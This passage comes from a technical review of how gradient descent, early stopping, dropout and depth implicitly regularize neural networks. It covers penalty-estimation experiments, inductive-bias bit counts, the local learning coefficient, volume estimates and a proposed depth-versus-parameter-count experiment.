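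3. Choose a family of penalties, such as λ times the sum of squared weights, and find the member whose gradient matches best.
4. Remove the training feature under study, add the estimated penalty to the loss, retrain, and compare the two networks.

Ridge regression shows how the third step works. In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and correct output 5, minimizing half the squared error plus half the sum of squared weights gives the weights (0.833, 1.667) and a prediction of 4.167. The remaining error is 0.833, so the negative loss gradient is 0.833 × (1, 2) = (0.833, 1.667). The gradient of the penalty (λ/2)·‖w‖² is λ × (0.833, 1.667). The two are equal in both coordinates when λ = 1, the strength we used.

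Gradient descent from zero passes through the same weights without any penalty. If we stop it at different points, the method gives these estimates:

| Weights when training stops | Prediction | Negative loss gradient | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | (2.5, 5) | 5 |
| (0.833, 1.667) | 4.167 | (0.833, 1.667) | 1 |
| (0.99, 1.98) | 4.95 | (0.05, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

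Early stopping therefore acts like weight decay that becomes weaker as training continues. The last row shows a serious limitation. The estimate there is zero, even though converging to the shortest exact solution is the standard example of implicit regularization. It would be zero at any other exact solution too, such as (5, 0). When a network fits its data exactly, the final loss gradient contains no information about why training reached that solution.

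A perfect match between gradients does not identify the penalty either. At (0.833, 1.667), the penalty 0.833·|w₁| + 1.667·|w₂| has the same gradient as the ridge penalty. But if we retrained with it, (4.167, 0) would be just as good a solution as (0.833, 1.667). Rudoler and colleagues therefore treat retraining as a stronger check than matching gradients.

### Where the method works and where it fails

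Rudoler and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover known penalties. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units using an elastic net, which penalizes both the absolute values and the squares of the weights. The estimates were accurate for penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties had too little effect to measure, and strong ones pushed most weights close to zero, where the researchers' smoothed version of the absolute-value penalty is indistinguishable from a squared one.

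Their second test was early stopping in linear regression with ten weights. According to a formula they take from Ali and colleagues, stopping after t steps of size h is equivalent to a squared penalty of strength

s / ((1 − hs)^(−t) − 1)

in a direction where the inputs have variance s. With s = 1 and h = 0.01, this is 0.58 after 100 steps and 0.0066 after 500. The full penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 unknown entries, but one training run gives only ten equations, one per weight. By combining ten runs on different synthetic datasets with the same inputs, they recovered the whole matrix.

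They also fitted a simpler matrix with ten unknowns to a single run. This matrix differed from the correct one, but retraining with it gave the same weights as early stopping. A penalty can therefore reproduce the result of training without being the one the theory predicts.

For the step-size effect, Rudoler and colleagues compared single steps of gradient descent with a precise numerical approximation of gradient flow, and used the differences to estimate Barrett and Dherin's coefficient. This method does not require the loss gradient to balance a penalty at the end of training. They present it as a check on their estimator against a known formula, not as evidence that the step size explains test accuracy.

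The method was much less successful with dropout. Theoretical work on linear models had suggested that dropout acts like a data-dependent penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 MNIST networks with three or five hidden layers, three widths and eight dropout rates, then fitted a single squared-weight penalty to each. The penalty explained only a small share of the squared loss gradient.

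They retrained ten of the networks from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the estimated penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty, and 97.86% with neither. All ten retrained networks did worse than the dropout networks they were meant to reproduce.

Rudoler and colleagues conclude that a single squared-weight penalty is too simple to describe dropout. The networks' exact fit to the training data probably contributed to the failure too. They all classified every training image correctly, so little of the loss gradient was left, and the estimated values of λ were only about 0.4 to 1.1 billionths. Even if a network's squared weights added up to 1,000, such a penalty would add only about a millionth to the loss. A more flexible penalty might match the gradient better, but researchers would still have to estimate it from very small gradient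 values.

### Why depth is harder to measure than dropout

Rudoler and colleagues state that their method requires a version of training without the feature under study, and that transferring a penalty between architectures requires a map between their weights. They did not estimate the effect of depth. The claim that depth is especially hard to measure is an inference from these requirements and from other results on deep networks.

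Researchers can turn dropout off and keep the same weights. Removing a layer changes at least three things at once:

- **The parameters.** Removing one of the five hidden layers in Khromov and Singh's deepest network reduces its weights from 19,584 to 15,488, and there is no natural way to match the weights of the two networks.
- **The functions the network can represent.** Removing one layer from the earlier zigzag network halves the number of straight pieces it draws.
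- **The starting function.** With LeCun initialization, removing a ReLU layer doubles the average squared sensitivity. Dherin and colleagues also found that networks with more layers started closer to a function that is zero everywhere.

We could widen the shallower network to restore the parameter count, but width also affects sensitivity. Starting weights are one likely reason why earlier studies of depth disagree, and we could rescale them, but the shallower network would still represent different functions from the deeper one.

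Similar penalties would be hard to tell apart even with a good comparison. Suppose two candidates have the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). If the negative loss gradient is (1, 0.005), both have an estimated strength of 0.5. If a measurement error changes it to (1, 0.015), the estimates become −0.5 and 1.5. Rudoler and colleagues proved that estimates become less reliable as gradients become more alike. In a linear model, geometric complexity and the sum of squared weights are the same quantity, so no amount of data could separate them. It is unknown whether the main candidates for the effect of depth have similar gradients in large ReLU networks, but this is plausible because many kinds of regularization lower geometric complexity.

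Implicit regularization may not correspond to any penalty, since Razin and Cohen's example rules out every norm. Rank is unsuitable for gradient matching because it changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined. Researchers could use a smooth substitute such as effective rank, but even in deep linear networks no penalty exactly reproduces the path of training. It is reasonable to infer that a simple penalty is no more likely to exist for ReLU networks.

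### Counting the information needed to generalize

Other researchers measure how strongly a network favors good solutions, without trying to find a penalty. In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) ask what fraction of the functions that fit the training data also reach a given test error. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the number of bits of additional information needed to select one that does. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, for example, we need 10 bits.

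They made this calculation for a set of functions built from a Gaussian kernel, a standard way of fitting smooth functions, and for a set of nine-layer networks trained from different random weights.

| Task | Kernel functions | Trained neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,568 bits | 37.6 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 bits | 327.3 bits |
| Omniglot (new characters from one example each) | 2,857 bits | 1,925.6 bits |

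The neural networks needed much less additional information on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they were already biased toward solutions that generalize. But the comparison combines the effects of architecture and gradient descent. The values are also extrapolations. At 37.6 bits, only about one network in 200 billion would reach the target error, so Boopathy and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of a much smaller sample and calculated the probability from the curve's tail.

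They also used the method to compare architectures. For SVHN, AlexNet provided 67.5 bits and the much deeper DenseNet provided 507.1. These values depend only on each model's published test error, so two architectures with the same error would get the same score even if they achieved it in different ways. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of DenseNet's advantage comes from depth.

### The local learning coefficient

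The local learning coefficient measures how many weight settings near a minimum have almost the same loss. It comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many parameter settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume usually shrinks in proportion to

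V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, so halving ε reduces the volume by only about 16%. A smaller coefficient means that we need less precision to specify the solution.

In a regular model, where different parameters always give different functions, λ is half the parameter count. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) argues that people have wrongly applied this rule to neural networks. In the duplicated-unit example, we fit a·ReLU(bx) to inputs that are all positive. The loss then depends only on the product ab, so λ is ½ at an exact fit with positive weights. If we split the unit into 1,000 copies, the loss depends only on the sum of their products, so λ is still ½, but the rule would give 1,000.

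Lau and colleagues also proved that smooth, reversible changes of parameters do not alter the coefficient, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects sharpness. But it does not measure sensitivity. In the example, it is ½ whether the correct slope is 6 or 60.

Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the solution with a noisy form of gradient descent, then multiplying the average increase in loss by n/ln(n), where n is the number of training examples. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy, although most of the networks had almost no training loss. The coefficient can therefore detect differences in implicit regularization where the final loss gradient is close to zero.

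The estimates depend on how well the sampling works. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling method has no guarantee of convergence and can take a lot of resources to tune. The paper's exact alternative covers only models with two parameters. The link to generalization also comes from a different setting. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) explains that theorists originally used the coefficient of the whole parameter space to analyze Bayesian inference, not gradient descent.

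### The probability of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself instead of how fast it shrinks. They start at the trained weights, move in random directions, and record how far they can go before the network's outputs change by more than a set amount. They then calculate the probability that random starting weights would fall inside this region.

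A few unusually long directions can account for most of the volume. With 1,000 weights, a direction twice as long as another contributes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, but random sampling will usually miss it. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use information that Adam collects during training to sample flatter directions more often. This raised their estimates, but they do not know how close these are to the true volumes.

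For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^(360 million). That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, more than are needed to store every weight at 32 bits. The estimate therefore does not show that the model has a short description.

Comparisons between similar networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in the normal way and trained another to fit the same data but perform badly on a separate set of images. The second generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although its volume had been larger earlier in training. The result does not show that gradient descent reaches solutions because of their volume, since the two networks had different training objectives.

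Comparing networks of different sizes would be harder, because a difference in volume between a shallow and a deep network could simply reflect a difference in parameter count. In these experiments, the volume shrank roughly in proportion to the allowed change in behavior raised to the power p/2, as it would in a regular model with p parameters. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that this scaling is due to their strict definition of similar behavior or to the distribution of starting weights.

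### An experiment to separate depth from parameter count

One way to separate the two is to add linear layers inside a ReLU network. Huh and colleagues did this to study accuracy, but their deeper versions also had more parameters. A better-controlled experiment would replace each 64 × 64 weight matrix in one of these ways:

| Replacement for each matrix | Weights |
|---|---|
| Two factors with inner width 64 | 8,192 |
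| Two factors with inner width 96 | 12,288 |
| Three factors with inner width 64 | 12,288 |

All three versions can represent the same functions. Researchers could start all three from the same function by factoring one random matrix in each of these ways, dividing its singular values evenly among the factors. Changing the inner width from 64 to 96 would then test the effect of parameter count at a fixed depth. Comparing two factors with three at 12,288 weights would test the effect of depth at a fixed parameter count.

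Researchers should train every version to the same loss and use small steps, since larger ones introduce Barrett and Dherin's penalty. They could then measure accuracy under the same attack, along with the average and largest Jacobian norms of the raw scores relative to the margins. Arora and colleagues' equation for the growth of singular values depends on the number of factors but not on the inner width. If it also describes the matrices inside a ReLU network, depth should affect the result and the additional width should not.

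This experiment would isolate the effect of depth on training, but not the effect of adding more ReLU layers. To study the latter, Rudoler and colleagues suggest using parameter-free skip connections. Networks with and without these connections can share the same weights, and researchers could subtract each network's initial output so that both start at zero. The networks would then have the same parameter count and starting function, but they would still represent different sets of functions, so any difference in sensitivity could come from the architecture as well as from training.
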